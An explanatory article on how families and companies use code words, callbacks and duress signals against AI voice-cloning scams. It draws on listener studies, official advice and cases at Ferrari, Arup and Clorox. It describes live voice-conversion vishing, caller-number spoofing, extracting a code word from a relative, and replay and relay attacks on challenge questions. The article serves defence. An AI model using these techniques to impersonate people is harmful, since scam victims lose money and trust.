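# Code words and duress signals for groups facing AI voice cloning

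## What a code word proves when voices can be cloned

A code word is a secret word or phrase that people agree on in advance and later say to show that they belong to the group that knows it. Sentries used code words to tell friend from stranger in the dark. Families, companies and public officials now use them on the telephone because software can turn recordings of a person into a voice clone, which is synthetic speech that imitates that person. The FBI, among others, tells families to choose a code word. Some groups also agree on a duress signal, which is a word, error or omission that a speaker under coercion uses to alert the listener secretly.

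Code words are so simple that people easily overestimate them. What a code word proves depends on how many people know it and who says it first, and no ordinary code word shows that the speaker is free from duress.

### How a clone gets onto a phone call

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes the stages of voice cloning. A neural network called a speaker encoder reduces a recording to a set of numbers that characterise the voice. A second network, the acoustic model, uses those numbers and a typed text to work out how the text should sound in that voice, often as a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's frequencies over time. A third component, the vocoder, turns this output into audible speech. The acoustic model has already learned from other people's recordings how text becomes sound, so the software needs only a few seconds of the new speaker's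 voice.

Cloning software isn't hard to get either. Consumer Reports tried six cloning products in 2025, and four let its researchers clone a voice from public audio after they ticked a box saying they had the right to (Arshad, 2026, *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*).

Typing each reply is awkward on a live call, though, because the other person hears an unnatural pause. *Realtime AI-Supported Voice Conversion (Deepfake) and its applications on Vishing*, by Alobera, López and Lasa, describes how they avoided this delay at the security company NCC Group ("vishing" is phishing by voice). The impostor talks, and software separates the words from the qualities of the impostor's voice, rebuilds the speech with the voice of the person being imitated, and feeds the result into the call through a virtual microphone. The team trained its model in a few hours on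 minutes of public recordings, using an ordinary laptop with a modest graphics chip. They also faked the number on the victim's screen. In tests commissioned by real organisations, they obtained confidential information and got email addresses changed and passwords reset.

Some scams don't need live voice conversion. Arshad describes how Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in California, answered a call from a man who claimed that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter. He played what sounded like her daughter sobbing and apologising, cut it off, and did the rest of the talking in his own voice. Del Mastro followed his orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. She then rang her daughter, who had been at work all day.

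### How well people hear the difference

Someone in Del Mastro's position has to judge both whether the voice is her daughter's and whether a human is producing it. Experimenters usually test these judgments separately, and the results differ.

Listeners often mistake a cloned voice for the real person's. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service and played pairs of clips to 304 listeners. The median listener said "same person" for 83% of the pairs that matched a real voice with its clone, compared with 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two different people with similar voices. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) tested 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners heard the same person in 69% of judgments on two separate real recordings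 of one speaker, in 59% when the second clip was a clone, and in 26% when it was another real person.

Dividing those last figures gives a rough idea of how much recognizing a voice proves. Listeners were about 2.7 times as likely to answer "same person" for the true speaker as for a different human, but only about 1.2 times as likely for the true speaker as for a clone.

People do slightly better when asked whether a voice is human or artificial, but they are still unreliable. When Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 people, they recognised 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. Accuracy in many earlier experiments falls between 60% and 80%, according to the review in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026). *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) repeated a 2021 listening game with 1,768 players and 138 speech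 systems. Accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, although it was only 61.3% for commercial systems. Accuracy on genuine speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. People have started to disbelieve real recordings, so a daughter in real trouble may need a code word to prove who she is as much as her mother needs one to detect a clone.

Even professional examiners can miss synthetic voices. In *Same Speaker, Not Human*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) tested two of the three examiners who routinely compare voices for Czech criminal cases. The examiners caught 94% of fully synthetic English sentences from a 2022 system but only 65% of those from a 2024 commercial one. In Czech, one examiner accepted every genuine sentence but missed 12 of the 16 synthetic ones from the newer system. The other caught all 16 but called most genuine sentences fake. Two people can't tell us much about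 examiners in general, but the Czech results look like a trade-off between missing fake speech and rejecting genuine speech.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could tell AI voices from human ones in the opening of a scam call. The four short scripts were a bank warning, a tax threat, a lottery win and a game-show prize. Two American men recorded them, and two stock AI voices delivered the same words, including the "uhs" and "ums". Each script had a calm and an urgent version, which made 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds, half human and half AI. Twenty-two people in the United States heard all 16 and answered "AI", "human" or "unsure" for each.

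Listeners got 132 of 352 judgments right, or 37.5%. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human ones. Listeners often took hesitations that the researchers had typed into the script as proof that the speaker was human. The roughly 41% who had taken cybersecurity training averaged 9.6 mistakes out of 16, compared with 10 for the whole group.

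Bhatti and colleagues call 37.5% worse than chance. That is too strong, because they counted "unsure" as a wrong answer: a listener who said "unsure" to a quarter of the clips and tossed a coin for the rest would also score 37.5% on average. Their other measure is more telling. It is called d′ (d-prime), and its formula is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of AI clips that a listener labels "AI", F is the share of human clips that the listener labels "AI", and z converts each share into a distance on the bell curve. The average came out close to zero, so these listeners applied the label "AI" about as readily to people as to machines. The sample is tiny, and the AI voices were stock voices, not clones of anyone, so the experiment can't show how a mother would fare with a copy of her own child.

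Hardly any of this research tests whether people can detect a clone of someone they know. Tang and Groh's listeners failed to identify the speaker in 78% of judgments. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that clones can sound as real as human recordings, but it also used strangers' voices. Close relatives may well do better in a quiet room, but the little evidence from actual relationships is discouraging. *You Creep! It Really Worked!*, a 2025 conference paper, describes calls staged among seven pairs of relatives or friends, with a cloned voice and a familiar number on the screen. The participants found the combination highly persuasive and could think of no immediate defence except a code word.

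### From how someone sounds to what someone knows

A cloning model reproduces pitch, timbre and rhythm, but it can't recover from a holiday video a word that a family chose in private. A code word therefore tests what a caller knows instead of how they sound, so improvements in cloning don't weaken it. Compromise does weaken it, meaning that an outsider learns the word through theft, trickery or coercion, or because a holder (anyone who knows it) chooses to reveal it.

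Xavier (2025) argues in *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* for a related habit of confirming any sensitive request through a second, independent channel. On the telephone, this usually means hanging up and calling the person back on a number already known to be theirs. A callback requires no secret, but the person has to pick up, whereas a code word can be used during the original call.

In this example, Ruth, her husband, and their grown children, Ana and Ben, share the code word "marmalade." They would use the basic terms like this.

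| Term | Meaning | Spoken example |
|---|---|---|
| Static code word | A code word that stays the same from call to call | "It's Ana, and the word is marmalade." |
| Challenge and response | One side asks something, and the other must give the answer that only a holder can give | "If I say harbour, what do you say?" |
| Duress signal | A word, error or omission agreed in advance that secretly reveals coercion | "Tell Uncle Peter I'll be late," from someone who has no Uncle Peter |
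| Rotation | Replacing a secret on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a leak | "It's the first of the month, so from today it's thimble." |
| Revocation | Making a secret or a member's access invalid after a leak or a departure | "Someone overheard marmalade, so don't accept it from anybody." |
| Replay | Using again an answer overheard in an earlier exchange | "It's me, marmalade," from a stranger who listened in last week |

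Rotating the code word limits how long an unnoticed leak stays useful. If someone notices a leak, the group can revoke the word, but revocation works only once every holder has heard about it, which takes a few minutes in a family of four.

### Who speaks first

Suppose Ruth hears Ana's voice asking for money and says, "Is that really you? Marmalade?" If the caller is an impostor, Ruth has just given him the code word. He can simply agree with her, then ring her husband and start the call with it. An impostor can also ask for the word outright by saying, "Mum, there are so many scams about, what's our word?" Because the question sounds prudent, a careful person may answer it more quickly than a careless one.

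A static code word can verify only one person on a call, because whoever says it first reveals it to someone unverified, who could simply repeat it. The sensible rule is that the person making a request says the word first, and the person who answered the call never says it, hints at it or corrects a near miss. This protects Ruth from someone impersonating Ana, but it doesn't protect Ana if she has reached someone impersonating Ruth, for example because a text message gave her a "new number" for her mother.

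Challenge and response is safer than a single code word, since Ruth can say "harbour" without revealing that the answer is "lantern". But if the family has only one such pair, an impostor can defeat it in three calls. He rings Ruth in Ana's voice, hears "harbour" and hangs up. He rings Ana in Ruth's voice, says "harbour" and hears "lantern". Then he rings Ruth again and gives the right answer. Using each question only once stops this replay attack, because Ruth asks something else on the third call. It doesn't stop a relay attack, in which the impostor holds both calls at the same time and passes the new question and answer between Ruth and Ana.

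### Membership, identity and free will

The right code word, from the side that should give it, might support any of three claims: that the speaker belongs to the group, that the speaker is a particular person, or that the speaker is acting freely. Forensic voice examiners use the likelihood ratio, which helps to distinguish these claims. It is the probability of the evidence if one claim is true, divided by its probability if a rival claim is true. A ratio near 1 means that the evidence doesn't help to choose between the two claims.

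The examiners' ratio compares "same speaker" with "different speaker" and doesn't include the possibility of a synthetic voice, so it can favour "same speaker" when the recording is a good clone. In the study by Malinka and colleagues, one examiner put four fully cloned Czech recordings from the newer system through a normal casework comparison. Two of them received ratios of 14.9 and 32.7 in favour of the same speaker, well within the range for genuine recordings. The examiner did not flag either as synthetic, despite instructions to consider the possibility.

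A code word can be strong evidence that a caller belongs to the group without showing which member is calling. Suppose Ruth hears the family's code word, "marmalade", in Ana's voice. A family member would very probably know the word and a stranger would have to guess it, so the word favors a family member over a stranger by an enormous likelihood ratio, provided that nobody has leaked it. But Ana's brother Ben knows the word as well as she does, so the ratio between them is 1, and the word gives Ruth no reason to think she is talking to Ana rather than Ben. The voice doesn't settle the question either, because Ben, or anyone he has told, could be using a clone of Ana's voice.

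To identify a caller, a code word must be a pairwise secret, meaning that exactly two people know it. If only Ruth and Ana know "thimble", and Ruth hasn't told anyone, then a caller who gives Ruth the word is either Ana or someone who got it from Ana. In Arshad's article, Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher who studies how voices persuade, recommends a code word that only two people know. Many families will use one word for everybody because it is easier to remember, and among four people who trust each other, this weakens the check only slightly. If several hundred employees share a word, it shows at best that the caller is one of them.

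A missing code word is weaker evidence than a correct one. Suppose, for illustration, that one frightened daughter in five would forget the word. An impostor who doesn't know it will nearly always fail to give it, so he is only about five times as likely to fail as she is. That is a good reason to make a callback and refuse to send money, but a poor reason to conclude that nobody is in danger.

An ordinary code word, pairwise or not, can't show that the speaker is acting freely. A kidnapper who is holding Ana can order her to say "thimble". She is about as likely to give the word under coercion as when free, so the ratio is again about 1, and hearing the word may reassure Ruth while Ana is in danger. Ana needs a separate duress signal to show that she is being coerced. Ruth still can't treat the absence of that signal as proof that Ana is safe, because Ana may be too frightened to remember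 Uncle Peter, or the kidnapper may already know that he doesn't exist.

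## Family safe words advised by the FBI and Starling Bank

Parents gave their children code words long before voice cloning existed, usually for school pickup. A parent who had to send someone unexpected told that adult the word, and the child was supposed to refuse to go with anyone who couldn't say it. In Pinal County, Arizona, a stranger drove off after a girl asked him for her family's word, according to Metro Parent's *Why You Should Have a Family Code Word With Your Kids*.

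Kidpower, an organisation that teaches children personal safety, was already sceptical of code words in 2015 because many children forget the word and an adult can trick others into saying it. If an adult asks, "Your code word is 'sea anemone,' right?", a helpful child may answer that it's "octopus". Asking for the word also takes time. At an amusement park, one girl stopped to question a man who had told her to come with him, and he used the delay to get close enough to grab at her. She ran away, but Kidpower would rather she had gone straight to the ticket collector. It advises children to check with an adult they know before going anywhere unexpected, which is similar to a callback.

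By October 2023, more than a year before the FBI's notice, security specialists were recommending the same device against cloned voices. In The Spokesman-Review's *Should you have a family ‘safe word’ against AI voice-spoofing scams?*, Dan Woods, a security executive and former intelligence officer, describes rehearsing a code with his daughters. It can be a question, he says, such as "What did you do with the wand?" One daughter, aged five, used to turn him into a puppy with a magic wand, and no impostor could have found that online. (Presumably he retired the question after telling a newspaper about it.)

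Some families kept a word they already had. Two of the editors who describe their safe words in Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* now protect their parents with the pickup word from their own school days. This is convenient, but parents create a pickup word to share it with people outside the family. The family may no longer remember every neighbour or babysitter who was given it to collect a child.

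### What the bank and the FBI advise

Starling, a British online bank, launched its "Safe Phrases" campaign on 18 September 2024 with the press release *AI voice cloning scams could catch millions out* (2024). The actor James Nesbitt let the campaign clone his voice and called the result a shock. On its web page *Safe Phrases*, Starling advises choosing a phrase that is short, "simple yet random", easy to remember and different from the family's other passwords. Relatives and friends should share it in person and memorise it, perhaps with a mnemonic for the initials. Anyone who must write it down should do so on paper and keep it somewhere safe. According to CNN, the bank also said that anyone who does text the phrase should delete the message once the other person has seen it.

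If a caller can't give the phrase, Starling advises hanging up, paying nothing and contacting the person they claim to be on another platform to see whether they can give it there. That last step is a little careless, because on a messaging app the real relative would have to type a phrase that the bank wants people never to share digitally. An ordinary phone call would avoid the problem.

Starling also tells people to change the phrase "every now and again", and immediately if it may no longer be private, but it doesn't explain how. Suppose Ruth, her husband and Ana replace "marmalade" with "thimble" over Sunday lunch while Ben is abroad. If they share the new word only in person, Ben won't hear it for months, and if he gets into trouble in the meantime he will say "marmalade". That is still decent evidence that he is Ben if the change was routine, but if the family changed the word because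 it may have leaked, an impostor could know it too. The family therefore has to remember why it changed the word, and it needs a quick way to reach Ben after a leak, such as Ruth calling his usual number.

The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024), a public notice dated 3 December, contains one line on family safe words: "Create a secret word or phrase with your family to verify their identity." The FBI gives no guidance on choosing, sharing, storing, changing or withdrawing the word. Some of its other tips fit a family emergency badly. It suggests listening closely to the caller's tone and word choice, although listeners in experiments often mistake clones for the real speaker. It also recommends hanging up and ringing back, but that advice is written for calls from banks and other organisations, so parents have to infer that it also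 applies to a call from their child.

Official advice has hardly developed since. In July 2026, nearly twenty months later, the lawyer and former Homeland Security official Matthew Ferraro recommended in testimony to a Senate committee that people agree on a secret word. In *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro* (2026), he extends the idea to close colleagues and advises choosing something an impersonator wouldn't know, but he doesn't discuss replacing it.

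Advisers disagree about what makes a good word. Starling recommends something random, whereas the digital-rights group EFF prioritizes words that are easy to remember, such as an inside joke or the name of a familiar object. EFF's advice is probably better, because an impostor on the phone gets perhaps two guesses before the other person hangs up, while a computer password may have to withstand millions. The word mainly has to be missing from everything the family has posted online. One of EFF's suggested follow-up questions, "what is my cat's name", is therefore a poor choice for anyone who posts about their cat on Instagram.

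### How common the calls are

Starling based its campaign on a Mortar Research survey of a representative sample of 3,010 UK adults, conducted between 21 and 23 August 2024. Of these, 28% thought an AI voice-cloning scam had targeted them in the past year, 46% didn't know such scams existed, and 8% said they would send whatever a friend or relative asked for, even if the call seemed strange.

The first two figures seem inconsistent. If 46% had never heard of the scam, only 54% could have suspected it at the time. Either more than half of those people believed they had been targeted within a single year, or many respondents reinterpreted an old call after the pollsters explained voice cloning. Either way, 28% is not a good estimate of how many people had actually been contacted by a cloned voice.

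Starling Bank says on its campaign page that AI voice cloning "isn't an issue our customers have reported". That could be true even if criminals really did try this scam on more than a quarter of British adults in a year, because people don't usually tell their bank about a scam that failed, and a victim may never learn that the voice was synthetic. Still, with that many attempts, the bank's customers ought to have reported some that succeeded.

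Other surveys have the same weakness. Ferraro cites one by Hiya from late 2024, which estimated that 26% of UK residents had received a cloned-voice call in the previous 12 months, but few recipients could have known for certain that the voice was cloned. Arshad cites a Gallup survey of Americans, which estimated that about 15 million adults lost money to scams in 2025. Of the scams that respondents reported, 12% involved AI or a deepfake. That 12% covers much more than imitations of relatives' voices, and victims can fail to notice the AI.

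For code words, Starling's most worrying figure may be the 8% who expect to pay despite their doubts. Teaching them to be more suspicious wouldn't be enough. They would also need a fixed habit of checking before they send money.

### Families who already have a word

Some families adopted code words without being prompted by a campaign. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues, 2025) reports six focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94, all from one independent living facility in the north-eastern United States. Many had already agreed code words with their relatives. The paper gives no count, and people who volunteer for an hour's discussion of scams may be more careful than their neighbours, so we can't tell from this how common the practice is. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of how blind and low-vision people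 prove their identity to government services, one participant said that older people she knew had received fake emergency calls in imitated voices, and that her family then set up code words without outside guidance.

Other members of the focus groups preferred to ask a question that only a relative could answer. One grandmother had used this on a caller who wouldn't give his name:

"I have three grandsons, so which one are you?"

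The caller hung up. She had prepared nothing and revealed only how many grandsons she had, but a caller who had looked up the family could have picked a name and continued the scam.

Participants thought shared knowledge was strong protection, but LaRubbio and colleagues add that it works only if the person first recognises that the call is suspicious, which better clones may make harder. One participant "couldn't believe" that they would fall for a scam like this. Someone that confident is unlikely to ask for a password when the caller sounds like their grandson in tears.

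### Remembering the word, and remembering to ask

For a code word to work, Ana has to recall it, possibly after a car crash or an arrest, and Ruth has to remember to ask for it while she believes her daughter is in danger.

EFF warns that people forget basic things when they panic, and recommends writing the password down because a telephone scammer is unlikely to break into the house to find it. A note by the telephone would help Ruth more than it would help Ana at the roadside. Hany Farid, one of the researchers who tested listeners on 220 cloned voices, told Scientific American that he likes code words, assuming people have "the clarity of mind to remember to ask". He and his wife occasionally quiz each other on theirs, because an unused word is easy to forget.

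Such quizzes are best done face to face, because drilling by telephone teaches relatives to give the word to any caller who asks. Text messages are no safer. One of the magazine's editors suggested a question only her family could answer, and a relative immediately typed the answer into the group chat. The family had to replace the question before ever using it.

Another editor, Ben Guarino, avoids the memory problem with an authenticator app, which generates short-lived login codes. He and his brother linked their apps to the same secret, so both phones show the same six digits at the same time. One brother asks for "your number", the other reads out the first three digits, and the first replies with the last three. This shows each brother that the other has the secret, and a stranger has only a one in a thousand chance of guessing either half. An eavesdropper can't do much with an old code.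 But neither brother can answer without his phone.

The advice about stress is plausible, but it comes from experience and common sense. None of these advisers cites an experiment testing whether frightened people can recall a family code word or remember to ask for one.

### Deborah Del Mastro's five and a half hours

Del Mastro, the Californian mother who paid a supposed drug cartel $5,400, later told her story for the Senate Special Committee on Aging's July hearing, *The AI Deception Machine* (2026), where Ferraro also testified. Her written account in *The Worst Day of My Life* (2026) is more detailed than the news reports and shows how the callers kept control.

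The first man asked Del Mastro whether her daughter had panic attacks, and then she heard sobbing. The question had prepared her for the sound and given her a reason to excuse anything odd about the voice. The man came back on the line and demanded $20,000. He told her to keep her phone charged, because if they lost touch she would never see her daughter again. She mouthed "she's been kidnapped!" to her husband, Paul, and left the house while still on the phone with the man.

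Del Mastro sent $2,000 from a Walmart. The man claimed that the transfer had gone wrong and demanded another $500, which she sent from a different shop. By then she had locked her keys in the car and called Paul to fetch her, and he sent $1,700 as well. About four hours into the call, she heard the voice again, saying, "I'm so sorry Mom, I love you". A second, harsher man then took over and got the last $1,200. The callers said they had released her daughter outside a Walmart, and Del Mastro phoned her daughter only after failing to find her there.

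A family code word would have been hard to use on the supposed daughter. The voice came on twice, said a sentence or two each time and, in Del Mastro's account, never answered a question. Short recordings would have been enough to do this, since the men also chose when Del Mastro heard the voice.

Del Mastro could, in principle, have asked the men for the code word instead. The Spokesman-Review advises asking either the relative or the fraudster for it, and asking the fraudster suits this kind of call much better. A parent can say, "Ask her for our word, and then I'll pay." A real kidnapper has good reason to cooperate, because proving that he is holding the daughter gets him his money. A bluffer has to stall or make threats. But a parent would have to be well rehearsed to think of this and to bargain with a man who was threatening to sell her daughter. *Woman loses thousands to scammer using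 suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice* (Leib, 2026) quotes Del Mastro, a Navy veteran, as saying that she is "usually very good in a crisis" but "totally, totally believed" the man.

Calling the daughter would almost certainly have exposed the lie, since she was at work all day and picked up when her mother finally rang. The threat about losing touch made hanging up feel impossible, but somebody else could have made the call. Paul was at home when his wife left, and once he joined her they had two phones between them. The callers could hear the couple but not see them, so a note saying "ring Sarah" might have been enough. The first man seems to have seen this risk, because he asked early on whether anyone was with the mother and later questioned her whenever she went quiet.

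The family has since shared locations through their phones, according to *Bay Area mom out thousands after scammers use AI* (Quigley, 2026). With location sharing, Del Mastro could have checked a map without ending the call or needing her daughter to answer. The map would have shown only where the phone was, but seeing it at her daughter's workplace would at least have given her a reason to ring there.

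### Callback or code word

On the day of Starling's launch, the Press Association noted that criminals might compromise a safe word. Its report, which LBC carried as *AI voice cloning scam warning issued by bank* (2024), pointed readers to Take Five to Stop Fraud, a British campaign that urges people to pause and consider whether a request could be a scam. The report also suggested that they "sense check" the request with a trusted friend or relative.

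A leaked code word can be worse than having none. Without a code word, Ruth may stay uneasy about a strange call in Ana's voice, but if the caller gives the right word, she may stop worrying and pay. She also has no way of noticing most leaks, because an impostor who has tricked Ben into revealing the word has good reason to keep quiet until he uses it.

Calling the person back doesn't rely on a secret that could leak. Friends Against Scams, an initiative of Britain's National Trading Standards, recommends using a different phone for the callback if possible, because criminals can sometimes hold the line open after the victim thinks the call has ended. But its factsheet calls a code word agreed in advance "better still". Age UK's *AI scams*, a guide for older people, recommends both callbacks and code words, and tells families never to share the code word by text or online.

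Which check is better depends on what has gone wrong:

| Situation | Callback | Code word |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is safe and has her phone | Exposes the scam as soon as she answers | The impostor can't give it, though a frightened Ana might forget it too |
| Ana has lost her phone and borrows one | Her usual number is no help | Works if she remembers the word |
| A stranger does the talking | Works, if necessary from a second phone | Works only if Ruth makes him get the word from Ana |
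| An outsider has learned the word | Still works | Falsely reassures Ruth |
| A thief has Ana's unlocked phone | He may answer in her cloned voice | Works, unless the word is stored on the phone |
| Ruth never doubts the call | She doesn't make it | She doesn't ask for it |

The best argument for a code word is that a relative's phone may be lost or switched off. Some focus group members said that calling back would be no use if they couldn't reach their relatives straight away. A daughter might really say "I've lost my phone, I'm borrowing this one", but an impostor would say the same to explain the unfamiliar number. Calling the daughter's own phone exposes the impostor if she answers. If nobody answers, the family can still use the code word to check who is calling.

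An unanswered callback also makes the frightening story seem more likely. Suppose Ana answers nine calls out of ten when she is free and none when someone has kidnapped her. Silence is then ten times as likely if the kidnapping is real. If Ruth began with odds of 1,000 to 1 against a real kidnapping, they are now 100 to 1 against. She still has a very good reason to keep her money, but she may not feel that way after the phone rings out. An impostor who has learned from Ana's posts that she is on a long flight can also time the scam for when she can't answer. Ruth should next try somebody else, such as Ana's office, her flatmate or Ben. One focus-group member suggested asking the caller who else in the family knew about the emergency and then ringing that person.

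The problem in the last row of the table is the hardest to fix, because both checks depend on Ruth deciding to use them. A family can get round this by agreeing to check every urgent call for money, however genuine the voice sounds. Friends Against Scams proposes a similar rule of waiting an hour before answering any urgent request for money. Such a rule could also help the people in Starling's survey who would send money even if the call seemed strange. An hour is too long for some genuine emergencies, but a callback takes a minute or two, and few honest relatives would object to one.

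A limited search found no trial of whether families with code words lose less money. In individual stories, contact with the real person tends to expose the scam. In February 2020, according to Ferraro, a Pennsylvania lawyer was about to wire $9,000 in bail money after hearing what he took to be his son's voice, when his real son phoned. Jennifer DeStefano, whose testimony to a Senate subcommittee is quoted in Scientific American, escaped a fake kidnapping scam when she learned that her daughter was safe on a ski trip. Del Mastro made the same discovery only after the money was gone.

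These stories probably undercount the times a code word worked, because a scam call that ends quickly when someone asks for the word rarely makes the news or reaches the Senate. A fair test would be to recruit consenting families, give half of them a code word, and call them some weeks later in a relative's cloned voice to see who checks before agreeing to pay. Researchers have already staged such calls among seven pairs of relatives and friends, so the method is feasible, but a useful trial would need far more families, and the calls would have to be frightening enough to be realistic without harming anyone.

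## Calls to company staff at Ferrari, Arup and help desks

A code word is harder to arrange in a large company than in a family, because the company has to identify people who work in different countries and may never have spoken to each other. An impostor who gets through can steal millions. A Ferrari executive still managed to expose a cloned voice in 2024 without a code word.

### The question about the book

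On a Tuesday morning in July 2024, a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages that seemed to come from the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) reports that the messages mentioned a big acquisition, told the executive to expect a non-disclosure agreement and asked for "utmost discretion". The phone number and profile picture were different from Vigna's usual ones.

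The impostor then spoke to the executive by phone, in a convincing copy of Vigna's southern Italian accent. He said he was using another number because the deal was confidential. He also said that the deal might run into problems involving China and that he needed a currency hedge, a transaction that protects a company against changes in exchange rates. The claim of secrecy explained the unfamiliar number and discouraged the executive from asking a colleague.

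By now the executive had noticed something slightly mechanical in the voice. He apologised, said he needed to identify the caller, and asked for the title of a book that Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier. The answer was *Decalogue of Complexity*, by Alberto Felice De Toni. The call ended abruptly. Ferrari declined to comment, so the details of the conversation come from anonymous sources, but Bloomberg saw the messages.

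The title worked as a pairwise secret, although neither man had planned it. They had shared it only a few days earlier, so the impostor was unlikely to find it in an old interview or a stolen database. The executive picked the question during the call, which left no time to research it, and the question didn't hint at the answer. Ferrari didn't have to distribute the secret, store it or replace it on a schedule, and the executive can choose another memory next time.

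The sudden end to the call was also evidence of an impostor, and probably stronger evidence than a claim to have forgotten the book would have been. A real chief executive might forget which book he had recommended, but he would probably say so and offer some other proof. Suppose, for illustration, that the real Vigna would say "I don't remember" one time in five and his line would drop at that moment one time in a hundred, while an impostor would plead forgetfulness half the time and hang up the other half. Then "I don't remember" would be 2.5 times as likely from the impostor as from Vigna, and a sudden end to the call would be 50 times as likely.

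A shared memory is a much weaker test of identity if it exists in writing. If Vigna had recommended the book by email, an intruder in either man's mailbox could have searched for the title while the executive waited. A question about a private spoken conversation is safer than one about Monday's meeting, because everyone who attended the meeting knows the answer and the minutes may contain it.

The method also requires that the two people know each other fairly well and that the real caller remembers the answer. If the caller forgets, the listener can ask a second question or call back. Rank may be a bigger obstacle, because an executive who calls the boss "Benedetto" can ask him to prove who he is more comfortably than a junior accountant can.

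### Fifteen payments at Arup

Six months before the Ferrari call, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email from someone posing as the company's chief financial officer in the United Kingdom. The impostor invited the employee to a group video conference about confidential transactions, according to *LCQ9*, the Hong Kong government's written answer to a legislator in June 2024. The employee suspected phishing at first, but Arshad reports that he put his doubts aside because the others on the call looked and sounded like colleagues he recognised. He then sent HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, in 15 transactions, according to Fortune (2024). The money went to five local bank accounts.

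Everyone on the call except the employee was fake. Police told reporters that the fraudsters had found video and audio of the real people on YouTube and recorded the fakes in advance, so the fakes never interacted with the employee (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). The employee recalled that the supposed finance chief spent most of the meeting giving instructions and then ended it in a hurry (The Standard, *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*). The fraudsters sent the remaining orders by instant message.

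The Ferrari impostor could hold a conversation but got nothing. The recording that helped steal $25.6 million from Arup couldn't answer questions, so nearly any unexpected question might have exposed it. The Hong Kong police recommend testing people through conversation, or asking them to turn their heads and watching for distortions. But interrupting a finance chief in front of apparent colleagues takes some courage. An employee in Hong Kong may also share no private memory with an executive in London, and so might not have had a question like the one about the book to ask.

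A callback to London before the first transfer would have been the most reliable check. The Macao government's *Beware of Artificial Intelligence Scam* notes that the fraud came to light through contact with head office, but by then the money had gone. Arup could also have required confirmation through the finance chief's own company account. In the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025), Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, says that the criminals didn't compromise any of the firm's systems. A message to that account would therefore have reached the real finance chief, who could have denied ordering the payments.

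Greig calls the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering", meaning that the criminals deceived a person instead of breaking into a computer. He later tried to make a live deepfake of himself with open-source software. It took about 45 minutes, and he didn't find the result very convincing.

Hong Kong police began counting deepfake fraud cases separately in 2023 and had recorded only three by the end of May 2024. One was very similar to Arup's. A fraudster posing as a finance chief contacted an employee of a trading company on WhatsApp, held a video conference of nearly 30 minutes and asked for almost HK$4 million. Police believe the fraudster was again playing altered footage.

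### Help desks and callers they have never met

Staff at an IT help desk, whom employees ring when they can't log in, often don't know the caller, so they can't check for a familiar face or voice as the Arup employee could. Archie Norman, chairman of the British retailer Marks & Spencer, says in the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that 50,000 people, including contractors, work on the company's systems. Intruders got in during April 2025 through what he calls "sophisticated impersonation", partly through another company. M&S expected to lose £300 million in profit before insurance and other recoveries.

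A familiar voice helps an impostor most when he impersonates someone prominent. The programme of the security conference CanSecWest (2025) describes a test attack by IOActive, a security-testing company. The tester trained a model to copy the voice of a client's chief technology officer, using recordings from a public podcast interview, and rang the client's help desk. The staff believed he was the chief technology officer for about 11 minutes. That is long enough to reset a password, although the programme doesn't mention whether they did. Because this was a single test with no comparison call in an ordinary voice, it is unclear how much the clone contributed.

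Falkenstein reports in *Deepfake Deception* that the firm's later tests combined clones of executives' voices with faked caller numbers. Help desk staff who see the right number and hear the right voice may think they have made two separate checks, even though the impostor faked both the number and the voice.

Intruders often get in without cloning a voice. In July 2025 the American cleaning-products maker Clorox sued its help-desk contractor, Cognizant, over a cyberattack in August 2023. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* describes the allegations, which Clorox supports with transcripts of recorded calls.

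The caller asked for a new password to an employee's account with Okta, a login service. The agent told him to connect to the company's private network first. He said he had no password for that either, and the agent replied, "So let me provide the password to you OK?", according to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025). The caller then claimed that his multi-factor authentication, the extra login step that usually involves a phone, wasn't working, and the agent reset that too. In further calls the same day, he had the extra step reset again and changed the phone number that received the employee's login codes. He used the account to learn about Clorox's staff, then impersonated an employee in IT security in the same way, and that employee's account gave him much wider access.

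Clorox claims $380 million in damages. Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for "a narrow scope" of help-desk work and had an inept security system of its own. But if the transcripts are accurate, the agents never checked who was calling. They also never sent the emails that should have told the employee and his manager about the resets. Those emails might have been a useful second check, since the real employee would have known he hadn't requested a reset.

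### Employee numbers, birth dates and one word for everybody

Following Clorox's rules might not have been enough to stop an impostor. The company had told agents to verify callers with a tool called MyID, but if it was unavailable, they could ask for the caller's username and manager's name instead. An outsider can often find a manager's name on a networking site, and many companies build usernames from employees' own names.

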